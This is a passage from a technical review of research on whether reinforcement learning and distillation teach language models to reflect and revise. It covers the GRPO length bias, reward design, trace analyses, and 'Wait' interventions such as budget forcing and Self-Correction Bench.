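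For reinforcement learning, Wolf and colleagues prove a narrower result about an idealised model that gains one extra attempt at a time. If each flag is correct with probability r, and r is above one half, the best policy for the next attempt divides the odds of taking a flagged step by r/(1 − r). With r = 0.75, each flag cuts the odds to a third. This is Bayes' rule applied to noisy evidence. The result describes what an ideal learner would do, and they acknowledge that it does not model the training needed to reach that policy.

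They also prove that imitation can be enough, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. If a model copies the transcripts of an efficient searcher closely enough, it will succeed nearly as often as the searcher. The condition is very strict. For a 90% success rate on at least 90% of problems, with a search 100 rounds long, the average prediction loss per step would have to be below 0.0000025. As stated, this condition could hardly be met if the searcher makes random choices, because no model can predict those with almost no loss. But the proof only needs the excess over that unavoidable loss to be small, so the argument still works with a modified condition.

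The guarantee also covers only new problems of the same kind as those in the transcripts. In the multiplication experiment, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the other model until the longer number had more digits than any in its training data, and then its performance collapsed. The two papers can both be right, because imitation can teach a model to search on familiar problems, but the skill may fail on unfamiliar ones.

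### Longer answers from a flaw in the formula

DeepSeek and others took growing responses as a sign that models were learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues point to a duller cause in GRPO itself. The algorithm averages the training signal over the tokens of each solution, so in a solution of length L with advantage A, each token gets a weight of

A / L

In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 solutions were right, a right solution had an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The weights per token, multiplied by 1,000, are then:

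| | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution | +3.46 | +0.35 |
| Wrong solution | −1.16 | −0.12 |

Training reinforces short correct solutions more strongly than long ones and penalizes long wrong solutions less than short ones. This gives the model an incentive to write more when it is going to answer wrongly. Neither effect depends on whether the extra text contains useful checks.

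*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that, because of these two effects, training only on right solutions should shorten responses, while training only on wrong ones should lengthen them. Similarly, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that in experiments with repeated fine-tuning, a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right responses.

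Liu and colleagues find that dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces another bias. If the model gets a question right once in 16 attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.24, compared with 0.5 if it gets the question right half the time. The division therefore gives the harder question about twice the weight. Very easy questions also get extra weight.

Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. It computes the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, and divides every solution's total by the same constant, such as the maximum response length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each algorithm. Responses lengthened as the reward rose in both cases. With GRPO, responses kept lengthening after the reward had nearly levelled off, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers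 much shorter at similar accuracy.

A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed the same contrast. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length. This correction has since become standard advice. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it when responses grow longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

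The bias probably can't explain most of the increase in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length. Liu and colleagues compared the average length of its responses with those of its base model. Right answers grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, so both became about eight times as long. The bias alone should have lengthened wrong answers and shortened right ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are harder, and a tendency to write more could spread from wrong answers to right ones. But the eightfold increase in the length of right answers suggests that longer working was also useful, or at least that something besides the bias encouraged it.

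Although PPO's formula does not contain GRPO's flaw, all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues checked also divided by response length. The best-known experiments on why revision grows used two of these implementations, verl and OpenRLHF, so those experiments are better evidence about accuracy and habits than about length.

### What a model must already do

Reward can strengthen only habits that appear in a model's samples, so in theory the model's starting habits should limit what it gains from training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

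After the same 250 steps of PPO, Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%, although both had started with similarly low scores. GPT-4o-mini counted four habits in the models' responses: verifying results, backtracking from failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the habits more often than the small one but still seldom backtracked.

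To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the small models, before reinforcement learning, on 1,000 solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. All five main sets of solutions included backtracking. With this preparation, Llama matched or overtook Qwen. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two, so it was selecting among habits that fine-tuning had supplied.

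Llama improved as much after learning from solutions that were all wrong as after learning from correct ones. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits shown in the solutions matter more than whether the answers are correct. This fits the idea that imitation can supply a habit and reward can then teach a model when to use it. But a solution with a wrong answer can still contain sound judgements, such as noticing that a sum comes to 31 instead of 32, so the result doesn't show that models can learn equally well from examples with bad judgement.

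Two control sets tested whether longer output alone was enough. One had no working, and the other had meaningless filler as long as the real working. Llama stayed at 30–35% with both. These controls rule out length as the cause, but they also remove the ordinary arithmetic, so they can't isolate the effect of the four habits. Plain solutions with no checking or backtracking would have tested that effect more directly.

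A second experiment came closer to that. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they displayed the habits, and used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both groups in the same format of question, thinking and answer. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on pages with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the control improved little. Together with the first experiment, this is strong evidence that a small model's starting habits can determine how much it gains from reinforcement learning on Countdown.

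This is weaker evidence about other tasks, because Countdown suits revision unusually well. Unlike in a competition problem, a model can check a candidate answer by comparing one number with the target, so it seldom needs to doubt a right answer. In the break-even formula, f is therefore close to zero, and almost any chance of fixing a wrong answer makes the gain positive.

Early in the Countdown training runs, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the remarks and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of reflective phrases would have fallen, even though the model was still rejecting wrong attempts and making new ones.

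### What different rewards do to length

A reward for right answers alone does not penalize the use of more tokens. Another check is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success even slightly, so in theory responses may grow until they meet a limit. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed such growth in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Qwen model, and then applied PPO with a plain reward for right answers.

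Both models' traces grew until many reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell because those traces never reached an answer. The share of traces over the limit levelled off before reaching 100%, which suggests that the limit itself penalized length. The prediction holds, but the software had the length bias that Liu and colleagues found, so the growth does not necessarily mean that the extra checks were useful.

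To control length, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that favours short right answers over long ones and punishes short wrong answers more than long ones. GRPO contains the same two incentives by accident, but here the researchers could adjust their proportions. The reward stabilised length and accuracy in Llama. With enough training, however, the model began to fill its answers to hard questions with repetition, and it less often used the word "alternatively", which the researchers treated as a marker for trying a different approach. A penalty on repeated phrases made the traces shorter and the model more accurate.

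Traces also grew longer when the reward for a right answer was smaller relative to the penalty for a wrong one, an effect Yeo and colleagues call "trained risk aversion". If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering has a positive expected reward once the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the chance has to exceed 80%, which favors longer reasoning in a risk-averse model. Developers can therefore get more checking, or at least more text, without rewarding revision directly.

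Switching between approaches more often doesn't always help. In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues discounted the reward so that tokens close to the final answer received most of the credit. The model changed approach more often, quickly gave up on ideas that did not work immediately, and became less accurate. The researchers suggest that the discount undervalued early steps that later led to a solution. This supports the view that revision depends on how training assigns credit to decisions within a trace, and shows that rewarding right answers can encourage too much revision.

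Their other results support the importance of starting habits in mathematics. Reinforcement learning added more than 3 points on MATH-500 to Llama models fine-tuned on long traces, but almost nothing to those fine-tuned on short ones. The source of the long traces mattered too. Some came from QwQ, and the researchers assembled others by prompting models for separate steps, including reflections with corrections. On TheoremQA, which contains university-level questions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 21.8% to 25.2% after fine-tuning on QwQ's traces but left it at 21.0% after fine-tuning on the assembled ones. This qualifies the Countdown result, because including reflection in the examples was not enough for reinforcement learning to improve accuracy.

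Yeo and colleagues also applied PPO directly to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become noticeably more common. Its responses got shorter, then longer again, but did not exceed their original length. As they lengthened, the trained model became more like the base model again, so the researchers suspect that the drift penalty was restoring old behaviour.

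They blame the missing reflection on the model's small size and on heavy exposure to short solutions during pretraining. The break-even formula suggests that the model's low rate of successful revisions may also have contributed. If revisions rarely fixed anything, c was close to zero and the reward did little to encourage more of them.

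## Analyses of finished reasoning: does reflection change the answer?

Rewarding right answers encourages revision only if revisions often succeed. Researchers have measured how often they do by examining the traces of trained models. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and tracked every candidate answer. Four of the models, including R1-0528 (an updated DeepSeek-R1), were trained by reinforcement learning and the other four by distillation.

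### After the first answer

More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Models trained by reinforcement learning and distilled models behaved alike.

The 90% figure exaggerates how much checking goes on. The researchers told their extractor to record every restatement of an answer, including a boxed answer that repeats the line above it, so some of these "reflections" are only a line long. Token counts don't have this problem. According to Kang and colleagues, text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The token counts in their appendix, averaged over benchmarks, give a range of about 15% to 41%.)

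Most first answers were already right, so reflection had few errors to fix and a gain of 3 points is not negligible. R1-0528 improved from 89.1% to 90.6%, which removed about one in seven of its errors. Across the eight models, reflection reduced the number of wrong answers by 7% to 19%, after accounting for right answers that it changed to wrong ones.

The results vary a lot by benchmark. The figures below are averages across the eight models. AMC is an easier American competition than AIME, and Olympiad Bench consists of olympiad-level problems.

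| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired | Candidate answers per trace | Tokens after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% | 3.7 | 2,780 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% | 3.4 | 2,700 |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% | 4.6 | 2,650 |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% | 4.8 | 2,880 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% | 5.6 | 2,060 |

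A small average gain can come from a large gain on hard problems. Suppose a model's first answer is always right on 80 easy problems in a benchmark and right 10% of the time on the other 20, which are hard. If reflection raises that 10% to 25%, average accuracy rises only 3 points, from 82% to 85%, but success on the hard problems more than doubles. Small gains also compound when a task needs several right answers in a row. A model that is right 82% of the time gets ten in a row right about 14% of the time, and at 85% it does so about 20% of the time.

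However, the table gives little sign that reflection helps most on hard problems. It corrected almost no wrong answers on AIME 2024 but seems to have corrected two in five on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark. The form of the answers may explain part of this difference. An AIME answer is always a whole number, but an answer in MATH-500 or Olympiad Bench can be an expression or a list. If a model writes one of two roots and then the other, the checker could mark the first candidate wrong and the complete list right, although the model made no mistake. In the human check, 6% of the extracted candidates were in the wrong form. Only about 9% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so extraction errors could account for a good part of the corrections there. A better test would group problems by how often the first answer is right and measure the gain from reflection in each group.

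Kang and colleagues also conclude that models reflect more on easier problems, which would be a poor use of tokens. Six of the eight models did give more candidate answers on easier problems, and a larger share of the trace came after the first answer. But all eight wrote fewer tokens after the first answer on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024. R1-0528, for example, wrote about 2,200 on MATH-500 and 3,450 on AIME 2024. Reflection takes up a larger share of traces on easy problems mainly because the working before the first answer is much shorter.

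### Corrections before the first answer

These counts leave out any corrections a model makes before it first states an answer, and the first answer often comes late. R1-0528 wrote 7,189 tokens on average before its first candidate answer, and 11,823 on AIME 2025.

Such repairs could raise accuracy substantially. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model has a 2% chance of making an error at each step. Without repairs, it gets all 20 right 67% of the time. If it catches and fixes half of its errors as it goes, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and it gets all 20 right 82% of the time. Self-correction adds 15 points, but a comparison of first and final answers would show no gain from reflection.

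The same problem affects Kang and colleagues' comparison of two open models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while its gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first answer. The results do show that the models did not learn to fix answers they had already stated, but the first answers could have improved because the models made fewer mistakes or because they caught more of them before answering. Both models had also learned from long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence about zero-RL.

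### Training on reflective traces

Models fine-tuned on long, reflective traces do very well, which is odd if reflection after the first answer changes so little. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues took correct traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, ending at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. The model that had written the trace then added a final response to each version so that the text did not stop abruptly. The researchers discarded the less than 0.5% of cases in which this response gave a different answer.

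They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version. To keep the comparison fair, every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 questions and the set with the longest covered 3,405.

Models trained on the longest versions of Qwen3-8B's traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for 0.3. The additional reflection took about 5,600 more tokens per problem, while the working before the first answer stayed nearly the same length. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, reflection contributed more, 1.15 points out of 3.8.

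The researchers suggest that training on reflective traces exposes a model to several routes to the same answer, which helps it start with a good one. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, reflection can be valuable in training data even when it is nearly useless in the trained model's output.

Traces that repeat the right answer more than six times contain few corrections to learn from, so this test was unlikely to teach self-correction. In a second test, the researchers tried to teach it using traces by Qwen3-8B for about 6,000 problems. Each problem had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed right ones. The researchers varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next candidate answer was right stayed between 5% and 6% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with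 no upward trend. Accuracy did not rise with the share of corrective traces either.

### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for reasoning shifts anywhere in a trace, including the part before the first answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, on cryptic crossword clues, and on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics. Sampling eight responses per problem, at four temperatures and many checkpoints, gave them more than a million traces.

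| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| All traces | 6.31% | 29.0% | 6.6% |

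The bottom row is the most likely to mislead, because about 70% of all the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves. Shifts would therefore look harmful in the combined figures even if they made no difference within any task.

The mathematics results are more informative. In all three models, traces with a shift were much less accurate, but hard problems may cause both the shifts and the failures. To reduce this confounding, the researchers used regressions with fixed effects, which in essence compare traces on the same problem. The accuracy gap shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. Differences between problems therefore explain more than half of each raw gap.

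The researchers also made the 7-billion-parameter model reconsider its answers at a temperature of 0.7. It was right 45% of the time if its first trace had contained a shift and 65% of the time if it had not. They present this as a check that the lower accuracy after shifts is not limited to first attempts, but one would also expect this gap if shifts mark the problems that a model finds hard.

Fixed effects can't control for differences between traces on the same problem. In the earlier theoretical example, revised answers were 14 points less accurate than the others even though revision helped. The gaps that remain here are smaller, so they don't show that shifts do harm, but they make it unlikely that shifts usually correct a failing solution.

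Shifts in approach did not become more common during training, nor did they become associated with higher accuracy. But training improved the models only slightly: the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 31% to 35%, and the two larger models gained 5 and 8 points. The prompt also limited mathematics responses to 750 tokens, which leaves little room to recover after abandoning an approach, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses ran to thousands of tokens. The results are good evidence that brief GRPO training of small models need not produce useful shifts in approach, but weak evidence about large models trained for longer.

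The shifts were also not entirely spontaneous. The mathematics prompt instructed the model to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, and the crossword prompt instructed it to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed.

#### The crossword exception

In crosswords, traces with a shift were twice as accurate overall as the rest. At a temperature of 0 they were right 37% of the time, against 8% for the others, but at 0.7 they were less accurate. The overall result would make sense if revision works best where answers are easy to check, as they are in Countdown. In a crossword, a solver can see at once that a word has too many letters.

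The evidence is thin, however. The test had only 130 clues, and with fixed effects the advantage fell to 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. At a temperature of 0 a model nearly always gives the same response, so the eight samples per clue are nearly identical. The 197 or so traces with shifts at that temperature may therefore include only about 25 distinct ones. In another table in the paper, which covers the same number of crossword traces, those with shifts were 6.2 points less accurate overall. The paper does not explain the conflict, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

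#### Two rates for DeepSeek-R1

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, and their paper gives two very different shift rates. One analysis found shifts in 0.4% to 0.6% of traces, based on 500 traces at each of two temperatures. The other found them in 4.7% to 5.2%, based on 4,000 traces at each of five temperatures. Chance can't explain the difference. If the true rate were 5%, a set of 500 traces should contain about 25 shifts, and the first analysis found two or three. The description of the method is the same in both cases, so something undocumented probably changed, such as the version of the model or the handling of its output.

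Both rates may be too low, and neither is a reliable estimate of how often DeepSeek-R1 changes its approach in ordinary use. The judge received only the first 4,096 characters of a trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, R1-0528 used over 4,400 tokens per problem on the same benchmark, so the judge would have missed most of a typical trace. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was also suspiciously low. In the larger analysis, it solved only 53% to 56% of problems when it did not shift, while R1-0528 solved 98.4%. The 750-token limit or strict answer matching may have prevented DeepSeek-R1 from working normally.

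The two main studies of mathematics also both miss small repairs that a model makes before it states an answer, without changing its method. Such repairs could be common even if both studies are right that late corrections and changes of approach are rare.

### A forced second pass

Models may do better when prompted to reconsider. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested this by querying a model again after it responded, with the same settings and an added cue such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose by 8.41 points. They conclude that triggered reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy", but the results for other models and tasks are mixed. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts of answers that changed between the two passes.

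| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

In mathematics, the smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because about twice as many of its first answers were wrong as right. At those rates, a second pass would stop helping once about half of the first answers were right. Qwen2.5-7B showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since it fixed wrong answers twice as often as it lost right ones. Llama lost right answers more often than it fixed wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The researchers ran the second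 pass on only a subset of the larger models' traces, and the subset was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B than for Llama.

The researchers compared three wordings of the cue, but they report no control in which the model made a second pass without a cue. Retrying from scratch can't explain the overall gain, because with the same settings a retry would be right as often as the first attempt. But the second pass also gives the model another 750 tokens and possibly a view of its earlier work, which could help it finish a solution that the token limit had cut off. A control with the same extra tokens and context, but no suggestion of an error, would show whether the cue itself contributes to the gain.

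A plain retry might also explain the paper's finding that reconsideration helps most when the model is uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In mathematics, the most uncertain fifth of responses gained 15.4 points from the second pass and the rest gained 5.8. Selecting high-entropy responses partly selects attempts that went worse than usual for the problem, so a fresh attempt would tend to do better even without reconsideration. Entropy is still a plausible guide to when a second attempt is worthwhile.

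### Better answers found and then dropped

A model can also reach a better answer and fail to keep it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, picture riddles that encode a word or phrase in the shape, position or sound of symbols. Solving a rebus often requires reinterpreting a clue, and the models shifted their reasoning more often than in mathematics. The researchers counted 0.53 "aha moments" per rebus, compared with 0.32 per AIME 2024 problem and 0.03 per MATH-500 problem. Much of the evidence about reasoning shifts depends on MATH-500, which may therefore be a poor place to look for them.

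The researchers scored the model's position at successive points in a trace. The score averages three things: whether the model's preferred answer is right, how much of the necessary evidence it has used, and whether that evidence supports the answer. A model can therefore raise its score without finding the solution, for example by reading one symbol correctly.

Models often found better positions but failed to adopt them. The share they dropped ranged from 7.7% for GPT-5.5 to 60.2% (653 of 1,084) for ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro. Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of the traces in which a model explicitly recognised a conflict between its answer and the evidence contained no effective revision afterwards.

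Even so, all eleven models' final answers were more accurate than their initial ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max improved from 50.0% to 58.4%, correcting 22.8% of its wrong initial answers and changing 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones. Newer models can therefore gain noticeably from revising on a suitable task. These figures cover only traces that showed both an initial and a final answer, so they may not represent accuracy across all the puzzles. Doubao's initial answers were right 85.6% of the time in this subset, although it solved only 41.2% of all the puzzles.

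Comparisons between the models are also uncertain because some show very little of their reasoning. The visible text averaged 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19,204 for Kimi K3, and the counts exclude any change of mind that doesn't appear in that text. Labelling adds more uncertainty. Against revisions that people had confirmed, the scoring method had an F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms, of 80.3%, compared with 65.3% for searching for simple reflective cues.

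Models may stick with a wrong answer partly because of the text they have already written. *AhaPro* took traces in which a Qwen model had noticed a conflict but still held a wrong answer, and deleted the earlier reasoning, leaving the picture, the task and a short statement of the evidence and the conflict. Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 25% of 60 cases instead of 57%, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 9% of 44 cases instead of 48%.

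Giving up a wrong answer did not usually lead to the right one. The share of cases repaired rose only from 10% to 18% for Qwen 3.7 Plus (five more puzzles) and from 11% to 16% for Qwen 3.8 Max (two more). When Qwen 3.7 Plus made three fresh attempts without its earlier reasoning, at least one was right in 16 of the 60 cases, but the model chose the right answer in only 10 of those 16. Deleting the reasoning also led to more errors on puzzles the model had answered correctly.

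Some of the failures had more to do with misreading the picture than with revising the answer. A written description of the picture raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points in the three models that received one. The study does not separate the effects of training methods, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning makes models better or worse at keeping a good answer. Like the studies of mathematics, it uses questions with one right answer, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro note that the effect of changing approach on open-ended questions is still unknown.

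## Interventions: adding, removing and tracing reconsideration inside a model

To test whether reconsideration improves an answer, researchers take a trace, make one change, such as adding the word "wait", and let the model continue. The question and the earlier working stay the same, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the change. Counting how often a model reconsiders can't show whether reconsideration helps, because hard problems cause both more reconsideration and more mistakes.

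A model's longer traces can be less accurate even when forcing it to think longer improves its accuracy. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled traces from their model s1-32B on AIME 2024 until every trace was shorter than a chosen limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that the model had mostly started on the right track in the short traces, and had gone wrong and backtracked in the long ones. When they instead forced the model to keep working, its accuracy rose slightly.

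Editing a trace may produce text that the model would never write on its own, so the model's response to the edit may differ from its behavior without intervention.

### Adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop

Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B by distillation, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. They then controlled the length of the model's reasoning with a technique they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends it, so that the model has to answer. To extend it, they block that marker when the model would generate it and add "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to end its reasoning. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

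Extending the traces in this way raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% (15 problems) to 56.7% (17 problems). The gain levelled off by the sixth extension, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The researchers also compared several words, extending each trace twice. GPQA Diamond, in the last column, is a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| What the researchers added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
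|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model could stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing, but the model had to continue | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The second row is the control that the forced second pass lacked. With extra tokens but no cue, the model answered 14 fewer questions correctly on MATH-500 and five fewer on GPQA Diamond. Adding "Hmm" or "Wait" prevented both losses, so the cue seems to do something that extra tokens alone don't. The results for "Hmm" and "Wait" differ by a single AIME problem, which is almost no reason to prefer "Wait".

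Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, later argued that most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking in *s1* came from the part of budget forcing that cuts traces short, rather than the part that extends them. Cutting a trace short makes the model answer too early, so accuracy rises as the limit approaches the length the model would have used anyway. Wu found the same curve in ordinary models that had never learned from long reasoning traces.

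Adding "Wait" had a much smaller effect. Wu added it twice to the responses of four models on AIME 2024, over three runs. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3, from 13.3% to 15.6% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 15.6% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It stayed at 77.8% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The largest gain was three more correct solutions out of 90. After the first "Wait", the models kept the same answer 70% to 99% of the time.

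Some answers also went back and forth. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model first chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after one "Wait" and returned to 9.11 after the next. s1-32B itself improved with the fourth "Wait" and got worse with the fifth. As in the older prompting experiments, stopping at the right moment requires already knowing the answer, which a user doesn't. Raising the temperature made the responses less repetitive but most of the models less accurate.

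For the four added models, Wu sent the whole conversation back after each finished response, whereas in the original procedure Muennighoff and colleagues extended the trace before the model gave its final answer. A model may be less likely to reconsider an answer it has already given.

Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether budget forcing would work better on a model trained by reinforcement learning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that it did not for one such model, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers discarded the model's final answer, removed the end-of-thinking marker, added "Wait" and let the same trace continue. The model used more tokens, but this did not restore the rise in accuracy that normally comes with a larger budget.

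### The self-correction blind spot

"Wait" has a much larger effect when the answer is certain to be wrong. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one condition, the error is part of the user's message. In the other, it is part of the model's own response, which the model then continues. If a model fixes the error in the first condition but not in the second, it must have the necessary knowledge. Tsui measures the difference as

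blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80 of 100 questions when the user makes the error and on 28 when the model makes it. The blind spot is then 1 − 28/80 = 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to real mistakes in solutions to competition problems.

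Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. For several models, the single word nearly closed the gap with a reasoning version of the same model:

| Model | Accuracy after its own planted error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (R1-0528) |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
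| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The two Qwen3 rows are the most striking because they compare the same model in different modes. With identical parameters, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in non-reasoning mode and 89.4% in reasoning mode. A model can therefore fail to correct an error because it doesn't start checking.

This is compatible with Wu's results. Every item in Tsui's test starts from an error, so revision can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model that objected to everything after "Wait" would score very well. On AIME, the distilled model in Wu's test was already right 78% of the time, and the problems it missed were probably too hard for it to fix by rechecking.

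The size of the blind spot also depends on who made the error. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then moved them into the user's message. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot therefore exists for natural errors, but changing the apparent author was not enough for the models to catch most of them. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, and warns that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

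Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median response in typical instruction-tuning datasets contains no correction markers, while the median in one large collection of reasoning traces is 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 traces with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The test questions were about mathematics but more than 98% of those traces were not, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting errors. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 reduced the blind spot by a similar amount, 84.1%. This kind of correction therefore does not require reinforcement learning on the model itself.

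One weakness of the design is that the location of the error also changes where the model starts writing. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a new turn. After an error in its own response, it is often at the end of a finished sentence, where it is most likely to stop, as it does in the "1 + 1" example. *The Self-Correction Illusion* addresses part of this problem by relabelling a wrong claim in a model's reasoning trace as someone else's. Relabelling helped more than repeating the claim within the trace or telling the model to distrust itself. The gains came mostly from standard instruction-tuned models, since models that already noticed the errors had little room to improve. The method also requires someone to find the wrong claim first, which is usually the hard part.

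### Banning the words

If "wait" is necessary for checking, a model that cannot write it should become less accurate. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* with a method called NoWait. Before sampling each token, the software gives every banned token, such as "wait", a very low score, so the model almost never writes one.

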